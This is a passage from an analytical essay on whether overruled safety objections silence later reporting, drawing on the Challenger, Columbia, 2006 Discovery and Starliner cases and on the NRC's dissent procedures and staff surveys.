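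After reading on 22 January that the programme would not seek pictures, Rocha drafted an email calling this the wrong answer, "bordering on irresponsible". In it he reminded his readers of the NASA posters that said "If it's not safe, say so". The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that he had addressed it to more than a dozen officials. He never sent it, but he printed it and showed it to a colleague. A NASA spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that Rocha had given the printout to a supervisor and had apparently not sent it more widely because of its tone. Rocha told the Board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. He had already raised the matter with his manager, Paul Shack, and would defer to management's judgment.

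The next day, Barbara Conte, who worked in mission operations, offered to pursue the pictures through her own channels. Rocha declined because he thought the programme's managers would still have to agree and he could not persuade them without definitive data. Conte raised it anyway. A flight director checked and called it "a dead issue", so Rocha had been right about his chances. That afternoon his team discussed adding a slide about the pictures to its presentation but dropped the idea. On 24 January, Ham's team heard a short spoken summary of the analysis. Nobody asked for pictures, and the official minutes did not mention the foam.

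Rocha stopped asking for the pictures but was still willing to correct the record on the same subject. On 26 January he wrote to his managers that Ham had probably left with the false impression that the analysis was finished. By then, Boeing's analysts had persuaded him that the damage did not endanger the flight. A refusal may therefore stop people from repeating a request long before it stops them from speaking up in general.

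### Futility, fear and deference

The engineers in both cases gave investigators and reporters several reasons for going quiet. The labels in the last column are an interpretation, and some reasons could fit more than one label.

| Reason | Who gave it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| There was no point in doing more | Boisjoly | Futility |
| Managers may hear an engineer and decide otherwise | Boisjoly | Deference |
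| Management's authority was intimidating | Thiokol engineers | Fear |
| He did not want to jump the chain of command | Rocha | Deference, perhaps with some fear |
| Managers would not change their minds without definitive data | Rocha | Futility |
| Peers and managers might ridicule them | Members of Rocha's team | Fear |
| People should stick to their own expertise | Engineers at NASA's Langley center | Deference |

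The Langley engineers had simulated a landing with two flat tyres, in case heat reached the landing gear, but did not take their worries to Ham's team.

People in these accounts mostly feared looking foolish in front of those whose opinion mattered, and none of the reasons in the table involves being fired. Similarly, the most common fear in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues was of being labeled negatively. Deference is harder to fit into the two beliefs described earlier. Boisjoly and Rocha both thought an engineer's duty was largely done once he had told his managers. Someone with that view may feel safe and still not escalate, so a promise of no retaliation would do little to change his behavior.

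Columbia also offers something close to a before-and-after comparison. Rocha asked on Sunday 19 January whether the crew would inspect the wing, and got no answer. On Tuesday he tried again, this time asking for pictures. After the refusal on Wednesday, he left the email unsent and turned down Conte's offer, and his team dropped the slide. This matches the experiments by Andrieu and colleagues, where a refusal discouraged people more than no answer did. However, this was only one team over a few days, the analysis was also becoming more reassuring, and some members kept looking for another way to get pictures after the refusal.

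### Did Challenger silence Columbia's engineers?

The Challenger override could have caused the later silence only if what happened in 1986 had discouraged Columbia's engineers, directly or through colleagues. The reasons they gave for their silence were about that week's refusal, their own managers and their lack of data. The accidents were 17 years and 87 shuttle missions apart. Boisjoly and McDonald worked for a contractor in Utah, and Rocha worked for NASA in Houston on a different part of the shuttle.

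NASA engineers could also have drawn the opposite lesson from Challenger, since the engineers who objected were right and their managers had to explain themselves in public. Rocha quoted NASA's safety posters in his draft email. This is a guess, but Challenger may have encouraged him to write it, and the refusal may have stopped him from sending it.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found similar organisational causes behind the two accidents, and Sally Ride, who served on both inquiries, spoke of "echoes" of Challenger. Both times, NASA had a tight schedule, too little money and weak safety staff, and information got lost on its way up the hierarchy. NASA reorganised after 1986, but later managers undid many of the changes, and the shuttle programme's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power over about a decade. These findings suggest that the same conditions produced two similar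 failures. They do not show that the Challenger override made anyone keep quiet before the Columbia accident, although an unspoken habit of deference could outlast the people who formed it and not show up in testimony.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that NASA and Thiokol gradually came to accept a fault that the design did not allow, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. The Board applied her account to both shuttles. The process starts with unexpected damage, such as a scorched O-ring. Engineers analyse it, conclude that the shuttle can tolerate it, and approve the next flight. They then treat damage of that size as normal and compare the next, slightly worse case with it instead of with the original design. This process requires no threats and hardly any silencing, and each step looks reasonable to the people taking it.

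Much of the evidence fits this account. NASA had waived a launch restriction on the booster joint six times in a row before Challenger. Boisjoly's own chart on the conference call listed the reasons he had been comfortable flying with the joint in normal conditions. In October 2002, foam struck one of the boosters on another shuttle, and NASA cleared the next flight without solving the problem. But Ham called the reasoning for that clearance "lousy" in an email during Columbia's mission, so she at least was not fully convinced by it.

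A run of safe flights can make this kind of acceptance look sensible. Suppose an engineer puts the chance of disaster at 10% per launch, a manager puts it at 1%, and an onlooker thinks each is equally likely to be right. After one safe launch, the onlooker should give the manager a 52% chance of being right (0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90)). After 24 safe launches, the figure is about 91%. Mulloy's appeal to 24 successful flights therefore had some force for ordinary launches, but much less that night, because none of those flights had taken place with O-rings colder than 53°F.

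Normalisation and silence can both reduce the number of warnings, but someone who has come to regard foam strikes as routine has no concern to withhold. The Board found no trail of escalating memos about foam like the one that booster engineers left before Challenger. Engineers may have been afraid to write them, or they may not have been worried. Normalisation probably explains more about the years before each accident, when few people objected, and silence more about the final hours and days, when several people were worried and stopped saying so.

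Vaughan's account also suggests another way an override could reduce later reporting. If managers overrule an objection and nothing goes wrong, colleagues may conclude that the risk was never serious and raise fewer concerns of that kind, even if they feel neither afraid nor powerless. The experiments on refused suggestions could not have detected this effect, because participants never found out whether the refusal was right.

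### Why accident reports exaggerate the pattern

Investigators study overrides that ended in disaster, and this selection distorts how often overrides appear to silence people. Suppose an agency overrules 100 objections. After 20 of them, someone keeps quiet about the next danger, and after the other 80, people speak up as before. If one in ten of the silent cases ends in an accident, and one in 80 of the others does, there will be two accidents after silence and one without it. An investigator who studies only the accidents will find silence in two of the three cases, although it followed only one in five overrides.

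On the morning of Challenger's launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried that ice on the launch pad might break loose and damage the vehicle's heat-resistant tiles. The head of its space division told his managers to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting, one of them told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this as a reservation rather than a refusal and went ahead. The Rogers Commission agreed that Rockwell's position had been ambiguous but called Aldrich's decision questionable. It found that ice had played no part in the accident. If the O-rings had held, few people outside the programme would have heard of Rockwell's warning or Thiokol's.

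Hindsight bias is a separate problem, because people who know how something ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The Board tried to guard against this, and it rejected Feynman's comparison of shuttle launches with Russian roulette. Someone playing Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill, whereas NASA's managers cleared each flight believing it was safe.

The Rogers Commission was less careful when it concluded that the top officials would very probably have postponed the launch if they had known all the facts. The officials said so themselves, but only after seven people had died, when any other answer would have been hard to defend. Aldrich heard Rockwell's warning on the morning of the launch and still went ahead. Thiokol's original objection was much clearer than Rockwell's, so it might have stopped him, but his testimony can't settle whether it would have.

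Measuring how often an override silences people would also require records of overrides that ended well, but such overrides are rarely recorded. The shuttle programme produced an exception in 2006. NASA had by then adopted formal rules for dissent, and it launched Discovery despite two recorded votes against the launch.

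## The 2006 Discovery launch over two recorded votes against it

On 17 June 2006, NASA Administrator Michael Griffin cleared the shuttle Discovery for launch, although the agency's safety chief, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Chris Scolese, had both voted "no-go". The flight, STS-121, would be the second since falling foam led to the loss of Columbia. O'Connor and Scolese wrote their objections on the flight certificate, which NASA put on its website, and both stayed in senior posts. Researchers can therefore follow what the two men and their colleagues did when later launches were in doubt.

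### A risk in the unacceptable range

Foam had broken off the fuel tank again in July 2005, on the first flight after Columbia. NASA removed the wind deflectors that had shed the foam, which left the tank's 37 ice-frost ramps as the worst remaining source of foam loss. These ramps are foam covers that keep ice from forming on metal brackets. A redesigned ramp did worse than the old one in wind-tunnel tests, and NASA's engineers disagreed about what to do next. According to SpaceNews, Griffin broke the impasse in April 2006, two months before the final review, by publicly announcing that Discovery would fly with the old ramps while engineers looked for a better design.

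The largest piece of foam known to have come off a ramp weighed about 0.09 pounds. According to *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* (Harwood, 2006), pieces of up to 0.2 pounds could break away in computer models and do catastrophic damage if they hit the wrong spot at the wrong moment. Engineers rated the risk "probable/catastrophic", which meant ramp foam would probably destroy a shuttle within about 100 flights. NASA planned only about 17 more flights, but it had never launched a shuttle with a system formally in that category. Wayne Hale, the shuttle programme manager, considered the risk too high to accept alone, so the agency's leaders had to decide.

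Senior officials voted on the launch at a flight readiness review, where specialists present unresolved problems before the vote. NPR's David Kestenbaum reported that about 20 officials voted and that only O'Connor and Scolese said no-go. Others also had doubts. Bergin's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* describes a safety panel at Marshall Space Flight Center that rejected the tank builder's more reassuring analysis and expected four foam losses from the ramps on this flight. A group of propulsion engineers from three NASA centres also called the risk unacceptable, though other engineers disagreed.

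### Two handwritten notes

O'Connor and Scolese both crossed out the printed words "I concur with proceeding with this mission" on the flight certificate, according to Harwood's *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (2006). Scolese wrote, "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle", and added that he would not appeal because the crew could shelter on the space station. O'Connor also based his no-go on the potential loss of the vehicle. He then wrote that he did not intend to appeal Griffin's acceptance of the risk and that he concurred with proceeding, restoring much of the statement he had crossed out.

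Both men distinguished between losing the shuttle and losing its crew. A foam strike would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit, and the danger would come on the way home. If an inspection found serious damage, the crew could wait on the station, which had supplies for about 82 days. NASA expected it could launch Atlantis to fetch them within six or seven weeks. O'Connor acknowledged to reporters that there would be no time to change the ramps on Atlantis, so the rescuers would face the same hazard.

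O'Connor also said he had voted no-go partly to make sure the decision reached the top. Normally, a dissent would have led to another review at a higher level, but Griffin had attended this one and formally accepted the risk there. After that, O'Connor saw no reason to "lie down in the flame trench or throw my badge down". He had in fact resigned over safety issues once before, in the 1990s.

Griffin's override was therefore mild. He heard both objectors in full and gave his reasons in public, and they agreed with him about the danger to the crew. This case is a poor guide to what happens after a curt refusal.

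### Griffin's reasons, and who should decide

Griffin defended the launch at a press conference that afternoon (SpaceRef, *NASA STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing (Transcript)*, 2006). He did not believe the "probable" rating, because the shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps and never been lost to them. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because even if the ramps destroyed one shuttle per 100 flights on average, the chance of 114 flights without such a loss would be 0.99^114, or about 32%. But a 1% risk per flight would also support his decision, since he proposed to fly only a few times before the redesign was ready, and the total risk over three flights would be about 3%.

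He also argued that a hasty change could make the foam worse, and that engineers needed flight data to understand why it came off. The government planned to retire the shuttle in 2010, and a delay in 2006 could force NASA to rush the last flights to finish the station. He considered it his job, not O'Connor's or Scolese's, to weigh schedule pressure four years ahead. He accepted that he was risking the programme, and said he would move to shut it down if NASA lost another shuttle.

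His broadest argument was that the Administrator has to decide, especially when the advisors disagree. "Advisors advise", he said, and NASA would not need an Administrator if its rule for launching were "we just make sure that no one is unhappy".

A unanimity rule would stop many safe launches. If each of 20 officials independently had a 2% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe flight, at least one would object about a third of the time. The rule could also discourage dissent, because an official who can ground the shuttle alone will face more pressure not to object than one whose vote is only advice. O'Connor may have found it easier to write "no go" because the flight could go ahead anyway. This is an inference, and the opposite is also plausible, since people may not bother to object if they can't stop anything.

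Griffin's argument about unanimity is less convincing against a narrower rule. NASA could, for instance, give a veto to the safety chief alone and still need an Administrator for everything else. Whether that rule is a good one depends on whether the safety chief judges that kind of risk better than the Administrator does, which Griffin's argument doesn't address.

### The critics, and a removal nine days later

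Some observers feared that NASA was again giving too little weight to its own experts, as it had before the Columbia accident. Hale and the launch director, Mike Leinbach, took the review as proof that it was not. Hale recalled that before the accident, some groups would never ask questions in the meeting and would grumble in the hall afterwards. Leinbach thought people spoke their minds more at this review than at any other he had attended. Both men had an interest in saying so, and they could judge how open the review was only from the people who spoke.

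On 26 June, NASA removed Charlie Camarda as director of engineering at Johnson Space Center. AP's *Shuttle Crew in Florida for Launch* (2006) reported that he had praised colleagues for voicing doubts about the launch. Engineering Ethics Blog's *Discovery Launch* (2006) quoted an email in which he had supported their "dissenting opinions". Griffin's spokesman denied that the Administrator was trying to stop dissent, according to Cowing's *STS-121 Preps Begin Under Cloud* (2006).

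It is unclear from Camarda's own accounts why he was removed. *NASA JSC's Head of Engineering Re-Assigned Days Before STS-121 Launch* (Pearlman, 2006) quotes an email in which he objected to how the centre chose future leaders. He also wrote that he had refused to give up his seat on the mission management team and had told his superiors they would have to fire him. In a later statement that NASA's press office passed on, Camarda backed the engineers' position on the launch but attributed his removal to a disagreement over management style with Mike Coats, the centre's director. He said he expected to serve on the mission team after all.

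Colleagues who knew only the order of events could easily have concluded that NASA punished him for dissent. Morrison and Milliken expect such beliefs to spread this way, whether or not they are true. Discovery flew in July and landed safely, so colleagues could also have concluded that the objectors had worried too much. The next launch was an early test of whether colleagues had drawn either conclusion.

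### Lightning before the next launch

On 25 August 2006, lightning struck the launch pad where Atlantis stood ready for STS-115. It was the strongest strike then on record at a shuttle launch pad. *In the Hot Seat* (Kummer and Stevens, 2016) reconstructs the argument that followed. Kummer and Stevens wrote the account as training material ten years later, partly from interviews, and NASA warns in a disclaimer against treating it as a primary source.

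Eight studs held the shuttle to the pad, and explosive charges had to split their nuts at launch. Pat Lampton, the newly appointed deputy manager of the booster project, could not show that the lightning had not damaged the circuits that fired those charges, because the boosters had been switched off and had recorded nothing. NASA's rules required a 96-hour test, and a hurricane was approaching. When the mission management team met the next afternoon, every other part of the programme was ready to fly, but Lampton was no-go for launch.

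The team argued with him until two in the morning. Over dinner, Griffin calculated on a napkin that the current could not have reached the circuits, and handed it to Lampton. Lampton asked how Griffin knew where the lightning had gone. By Lampton's account, O'Connor told him during the dinner break that he would vote no-go if Lampton did. Griffin had overruled O'Connor ten weeks earlier, and O'Connor was again prepared to oppose a launch that Griffin wanted.

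Hale ended the night by telling everyone to bring Lampton whatever data they had. The next day, Cary Ralston of the contractor ATK pointed out that 400 temperature sensors glued to the outside of the booster motors still worked. The sensors were much easier to damage than the shielded circuits, so a surge strong enough to harm the circuits should have destroyed some of the sensors. Lampton accepted this and changed his vote. Specialists also found that the instruments other teams had relied on were too slow to register lightning, so those teams had to revise their reasons for voting "go". Atlantis launched on 9 September, after further delays for weather and a faulty sensor.

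Nobody overruled Lampton, partly because the written rule required evidence that the circuits worked. In 1986 the burden of proof had been reversed, and Thiokol's engineers had to show that launching was unsafe. Hale recalled that before Columbia, an objector had to show a clear and present danger to stop a launch.

### A launch that the objectors stopped

In November 2008, a fragment broke off a hydrogen valve during a shuttle flight. Another fragment could puncture a fuel line during the climb to orbit, when the crew could not shelter on the station. Discovery's next mission, STS-119, needed three readiness reviews.

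At the first review, on 3 February 2009, engineering and safety staff argued that they did not understand the problem well enough to estimate the risk. At the second, on 20 February, the shuttle programme recommended flying anyway. In *STS-119*, Bergin (2009) reported that several participants had arrived intending to dissent, and called such dissent a regular and welcome part of these meetings.

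*Getting to "Yes"* (Kohut and Cohen, 2013), a NASA magazine article, describes the 14 hours that followed. Results were still arriving during the meeting. Gene Grush, an engineer, learned by phone that a test had used fragments of the wrong hardness. He then had to stand up and tell more than a hundred people that the encouraging results were less reliable than they looked. Towards the end, Bill Gerstenmaier, the head of space operations, described how a delay would set back the station and the shuttle schedule. A few people took this as pressure to approve the launch, and others as useful context. He gave the groups forty minutes to confer and then polled them.

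Engineering, safety and some centre directors opposed the launch. *Shuttle launch put on hold* (Harwood, 2009) reports that Gerstenmaier and the programme manager, John Shannon, wanted to fly but were in the minority. They put the flight on hold. During the delay, engineers worked out how to find cracks in the valves with an electrical probe, a method they had at first dismissed. A third review approved the launch on 6 March, and Discovery flew safely on 15 March. As they left the second review, Joyce Seriale-Grush had told a colleague that "we had to say that we weren't ready and people listened to us", and that it had not always been like that.

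The opponents included Coats, who had removed Camarda in 2006, and the engineering directorate led by Camarda's replacement, Steve Altemus. If Camarda's removal had discouraged Johnson's engineering leaders from objecting, that effect had ended within three years.

These two episodes are good evidence that Griffin's override did not silence NASA's senior objectors. They do not show that NASA had become better at listening to a minority, because in 2009 the objectors were the majority and the danger was to the crew. They show even less about junior staff. O'Connor and Scolese ran offices whose job was to give independent advice, Lampton could cite a written rule, and the opponents in 2009 had whole departments behind them. An engineer who doubts a result her own manager has accepted has none of these. Nobody counted the concerns that staff kept to themselves. After Columbia, NASA had also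 trained its mission managers to handle disagreement, which could have kept people talking whatever they thought of the 2006 vote.

### NASA's formal dissent procedure

NASA also has a written dissent procedure for people without O'Connor's rank. It appears in the *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook* (NASA, 2020), whose December 2023 revision carries an expiry date of January 2025. An employee can agree to a decision, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. Formal dissent is for a substantive disagreement that the employee thinks is important enough for higher-level managers to review.

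In a 2023 guide for staff at NASA's Goddard centre, Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner (2023), in *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent*, explained that any individual or organisation can file one, regardless of seniority, once someone has made the decision. The dissenter starts with a technical authority, an official for engineering, safety or health whose funding and reporting line are separate from the project's. The handbook and the guide together give these steps:

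1. The dissenter tells the technical authority and specifically asks NASA to record and resolve the disagreement as a formal dissent.
2. Both sides establish which facts they agree on, and set out their positions, reasons and recommendations.
3. They present the case together to the next level of management, which decides.
4. A dissenter who is unhappy with the outcome or the process can appeal to the level above, and so on up to the Administrator. A centre director can ask for a faster hearing at any level.
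5. An official who rejects the dissent must explain why, both to the dissenter and to the managers above.
6. The technical authority makes sure that the file documents the dissent and its outcome.

NASA forbids retribution. Hyde and colleagues also expect technical authorities to seek out people who may disagree and try to resolve the disagreement before anyone files a dissent. This could help a nervous engineer or become pressure not to file.

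The fifth step matters most for later reporting because it prevents a written objection from going unanswered. But the procedure asks only for a "timely" review and sets no firm deadline, and managers sometimes have only hours before a launch. It also requires a clear and sound rationale and excludes "vague or unyielding opposition". An engineer who has an odd reading but no analysis could fail that test. Columbia's engineers were in a similar position when they requested pictures. An engineer who says "We don't understand this yet" can meet the test by listing what is missing, as the valve engineers did in 2009.

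Hyde and colleagues discourage "churn", which includes letting a dispute drag on without filing a formal dissent, and continuing to disagree after a dissent has gone high enough to satisfy the person who filed it. Discouraging churn protects managers from endless argument, but someone who has lost once may hesitate to come back with new evidence.

### What investigators found after Starliner

The procedure was in force when Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed on the approach, and NASA and Boeing argued for weeks over whether the crew could safely return in the capsule. NASA set up an independent investigation in February 2025. It published the findings a year later and classified the flight as its most serious kind of mishap.

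According to The Space Review's *We failed them*, the investigators interviewed 66 people about how the organisations had worked. Some felt that, as at Thiokol, it was up to them to show the capsule was unsafe rather than up to Boeing to show it was safe. Others described yelling in meetings.

*NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026) reproduces the investigators' conclusion that "organizational silence" arose because staff believed the leaders of NASA's commercial crew programme had made up their minds before hearing everyone. One interviewee recalled colleagues saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants." The technical authorities, independent officials who are supposed to guide others through a formal dissent, were among those who felt undervalued or ignored, and they too felt that objecting was futile.

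The Starliner investigators traced the silence to leaders who seemed to have already decided, rather than to one overruled objection. But Griffin had announced in April 2006 that Discovery would fly with the old ramps, and people still argued with him in June. Perhaps they believed he would listen, or perhaps the memory of losing Columbia three years earlier prompted them to speak. The Starliner interviews were also retrospective, and a bitter dispute may have affected what people remembered.

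The people who asked "Why bother?" turned out to be too pessimistic. After higher-ranking officials stepped in to ensure engineers analysed more data, NASA sent Starliner home empty in September 2024, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule the following March. The investigators found that discussion had improved later in the mission, after Boeing replaced some key people on its team.

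## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's formal dissent procedures and staff surveys

The Starliner investigators interviewed NASA staff after the mission and learned that the staff had kept quiet. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors, has surveyed its own staff about speaking up since 1994. It also has two formal procedures for dissent. One lets staff refuse to endorse a document before the agency issues it, and the other lets them challenge a position the agency has adopted.

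Most of the published survey figures come from an internal study of reprisal, which makes up most of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018). David Lochbaum, who worked on nuclear safety at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, had requested the study. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018), Lochbaum named the study's author as Renee Pedersen, who had managed both procedures for many years.

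### Refusing to endorse a draft

Before the NRC issues a document, it passes a draft around for staff to endorse, which the agency calls concurrence. Since 2006, someone who disagrees has been able to file a non-concurrence. Under the rules in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Non-Concurrence Process* (2020), this right belongs to employees who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document, or whose names are on its sign-off list. Other employees need a manager's permission, and contractors cannot file. The procedure runs as follows:

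1. The employee first tries to settle the disagreement in conversation.
2. She fills in a form with her reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission and what she would do instead. She can ask for a written answer and for publication.
3. The manager of the dissent programme checks that she is eligible. He or she may also bring her together with the decision-maker to look for an agreement, a step called rapid resolution.
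4. Her supervisor reads and signs the form, and must add comments if she asked for a written answer.
5. A senior executive, normally the one above the official who will sign the document, oversees the review. A coordinator agrees a summary of the issues with her and drafts the agency's response.
6. The form goes to everyone on the sign-off list, and people who have already endorsed the document can withdraw their endorsement.
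7. The executive signs the form, and the official can then issue the document even if she still disagrees.

An NRC non-concurrence comes before a decision, whereas NASA's formal dissent begins after one. The document normally waits during the non-concurrence process, and managers must not hold the objector responsible for the delay. In rare cases the official can sign it early, after consulting the head of the Office of Enforcement, which runs both of the NRC's dissent procedures.

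The sixth step could strongly affect later reporting. Colleagues on the sign-off list see the objector's reasons directly instead of hearing about an override second-hand. If she asked for a written answer, they also see why the agency disagreed. The rules call for enough detail for an independent reader to follow the decision. Nobody has measured whether seeing these reasons makes colleagues more willing to object.

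The agency keeps every form for as long as it keeps the disputed document, and lists closed cases on an internal website. It publishes a form only if the objector asks and management agrees, although anyone can request it under freedom of information law. If the objector changes her mind and endorses the document, the agency still keeps the form, but the document does not mention the dispute.

An employee can also disagree more quietly by asking to come off the sign-off list, and the agency then deletes her box from the official copy. Her supervisor has to tell the signer why, but later readers of that copy can't see that she objected, and the agency does not count her objection as a non-concurrence.

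### Challenging a position the agency has adopted

The second procedure, the differing professional opinion, dates from 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island reactor accident. It is a written challenge to an established technical, legal or policy position. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023), almost any employee or contractor can file one, including someone who has already lost a non-concurrence on the same issue.

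*Stifling Dissent* (Van Schooten and Schwellenbach, 2020), a report for the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes how the NRC reviews a formal dissent. A panel of at least three people examines the challenge. Where possible, they have relevant expertise and work outside the chains of command involved, and one should come from a list that the objector supplies. The panel agrees on a summary of the issues with the objector, reads internal documents, interviews staff and writes a report. An office director or regional administrator then decides. An objector who loses can appeal to the executive director for operations, a senior career official whose decision is final. Contractors cannot appeal. An objector who wants to stay anonymous can work through a surrogate.

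The agency aims to decide a case within 135 business days and any appeal within another 77, about ten months in total. The evaluator in the invented launch meeting could use something like a non-concurrence on Monday if her name were on the release document. The junior engineer could do so only if he had worked on the document or a manager let him. After Thursday, only the slower procedure would be open to them, and the lab might have replaced the model by the time a panel reported. The panel could still decide whether tests on an earlier version are good enough for the next release.

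The agency will not consider the same challenge twice without significant new information, which is a firmer version of NASA's advice against "churn".

Staff file few formal objections of either kind. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach put the average for 2010 to 2018 at almost 15 non-concurrences and just over three differing professional opinions a year. A 2017 survey suggests the agency had about 3,200 employees, which works out to roughly one filing a year for every 175 people. A low count could mean that staff trust their leaders or that they keep their concerns to themselves. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach point out that people have less need of a special channel when leaders already welcome dissent.

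In 2019, an NRC employee appealed the rejection of his challenge concerning reactor fuel, and the agency clarified its policies. The executive director praised his "critical thinking". But in 2017 Troy Pruett, who directed reactor projects in one of the agency's regions and had filed a challenge himself, complained that senior executives called these filings "nuclear bombs".

### What the staff surveys found

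In 1994 the agency asked all employees about the climate for filing a differing professional opinion. Only 25% found it favourable, 40% did not, and 33% had no opinion. Some wrote that filing was "suicidal to your career".

Later surveys, which the agency's inspector general ran, asked about speaking up more generally. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reprisal study gives these shares of staff who agreed:

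| Statement | Earlier survey | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up most of the time | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| People can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |
| Management actively tries to detect and prevent retaliation | 57% (2012) | 49% |

The first two rose substantially but did not change significantly after 2009. The third fell, though another 36% in 2015 said they didn't know, which is reasonable for something most staff never see. In the same survey, 20% said they had heard within the past year of someone getting a negative reaction after raising a differing view.

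In a 2015 survey, about 62% of NRC staff who responded were willing to use the formal dissent procedures and about 15% were not. Of those who were unwilling, 82% gave fear of negative consequences as a reason, or about 12% of all respondents. The remaining quarter or so of respondents were unsure and were not asked why. An overruled objection may be most likely to change the minds of this group.

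The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) reports that 15% of staff were willing to file a differing professional opinion. The staff survey found that 16% were *unwilling*, so the report appears to have reversed the result. Pedersen may have made a similar mistake when she wrote that about a third of staff thought the procedures harmed careers. The survey asked whether the procedures had *no* negative effect. In an earlier result that Van Schooten and Schwellenbach cite, 36% agreed that differing professional opinions did no harm, 46% were unsure and 18% disagreed.

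Falling response rates also make the trend harder to interpret. The share of staff who answered the inspector general's survey fell from 87% in 2009 to 79% in 2012 and 70% in 2015. If 77% of those who answered in 2015 felt safe, the true share of all staff could be from 54%, if nobody who skipped the survey felt safe, to 84%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who are afraid to speak or think it pointless may also skip surveys. Pedersen noted that few employees thought the previous survey had led to significant action.

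Of the departing NRC employees who answered an exit survey between January 2014 and March 2017, 7% said fear of reprisal was a factor in their decision to leave.

### What people who filed objections reported

The Office of Enforcement also surveyed people who had used the procedures. The results for non-concurrence, reported in 2014 in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent*, were much worse than those for staff in general:

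| What users of non-concurrence reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Poor performance review afterwards | 75% |
| Exclusion from work activities | 63% |
| Loss of a promotion | 25% |
| Verbal abuse by supervisors or colleagues | 25% |
| Full consideration of their views before the decision | 32% |

An agency spokesman answered that not every objection ended badly. He pointed to the head of the risk analysis division, who had objected to a staff paper on renewing reactor licences and still had his job. That shows a senior manager could object and keep his job, but it is weaker evidence that an ordinary engineer could.

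Few people could have answered because few had filed, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The agency redacted the response counts and the users' answers in the study it released. Lochbaum published a leaked, unredacted page on the other procedure, for differing professional opinions. Its percentages suggest that about nine people who had filed these opinions replied to the 2013 survey, and possibly only one to the 2016 survey, so Van Schooten and Schwellenbach's report that 100% of the 2016 respondents had suffered negative consequences may describe a single person.

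Performance ratings offer a partial check on these accounts. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* (October 2010) examined the ratings. According to Pedersen, the auditors confirmed that several people had received a lower rating in the period just after they filed, but could not establish that the filing was the cause.

Some filers' ratings would have fallen even if no manager held the objection against them. If a fifth of all employees get a lower rating in a typical year, about three of every 15 filers would too. Detecting reprisal would require comparing filers with similar colleagues who did not file. Even then, a difference might not be due to reprisal, since people already in conflict with their managers may be more likely both to file and to get poor ratings.

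The survey of users comes close to measuring what happens after an override, but the published results do not separate people who won from people who lost. The agency could make that comparison because each non-concurrence form records whether the employee agreed in the end, still disagreed or got part of what they wanted. If those who lost were less likely to file again than those who won, despite similar chances to object, that would be some evidence that overrides discourage later reports.

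### When a rumour is enough

Pedersen found that the data did not "conclusively identify" widespread reprisal or a chilled work environment, the agency's term for a chilling effect that extends beyond an isolated case. She also thought that perceptions of reprisal might be keeping some staff from raising concerns. Neither conclusion could be firm, because the all-staff surveys had never asked respondents whether they had suffered reprisal themselves.

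Lochbaum argues that the study shows the agency is chilled by its own definitions. In the study's version, a chilling effect requires only a *perception* that managers suppress, discourage or punish concerns, and a work environment is chilled if this affects several people. He is right about the wording, but almost any large organisation would count as chilled by that test.

When 20% or more of a nuclear plant's workers report fear of retaliation, the NRC has historically treated this as a possible problem for the plant's managers to address. Pedersen estimated that about 20% of the NRC's own staff believed that speaking up could bring reprisal, a result that could have led the NRC to question a plant. In a separate government survey in 2017, 17% of NRC respondents disagreed that they could raise concerns without negative consequences, down from 20% a year earlier.

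Pedersen found only about five reports of reprisal over three years, but the staff union kept hearing from employees who were afraid to speak up. She suggested that people who suffer reprisal may not report it for fear of disbelief, inaction or more retaliation, though she said she had no data to test this. If she is right, counts of reprisal complaints are as unreliable as counts of safety concerns.

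Pedersen thinks perceived retaliation matters as much as actual retaliation. In her example, an employee keeps pressing a disagreement and then has a training course cancelled for an unrelated reason. The employee may conclude that managers are punishing her, and if the story becomes what Pedersen calls "office lore", it can change how many others behave. Morrison and Milliken describe the same thing happening after a missed promotion.

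The 20% who had heard of a negative reaction would amount to more than 600 people if the rest of the staff were like those who answered, but staff filed only about 18 formal objections a year. Many of the stories may have been about informal disagreements, which the question also covered, or a few stories may have spread widely. The survey can't distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies. Punishing managers who retaliate would help if they were retaliating over informal disagreements, but it would do little about a false story that many staff already believe.

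To stop such stories, Pedersen proposed a panel to advise supervisors before they took action against someone who had raised a concern. In the training example, the panel might suggest that the supervisor tell the employee about the budget cut and announce at the next staff meeting that all similar courses were cancelled. Some members of the working group behind the study thought the panel was unnecessary. A lab could apply the idea without a panel. For instance, if a reorganisation moves an evaluator soon after she objected to a release, the lab could explain the reorganisation to her whole team.

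### Changes to the rules since 2018

The NRC has since filled some of the gaps that Pedersen identified. In 2018 it had no specific policy on reprisal against employees who raised safety concerns outside the formal procedures. By 2023 it had a separate policy, run by its personnel office, for handling allegations of retaliation. The newer rules also provide for collecting data on reprisal complaints so that the agency can count them.

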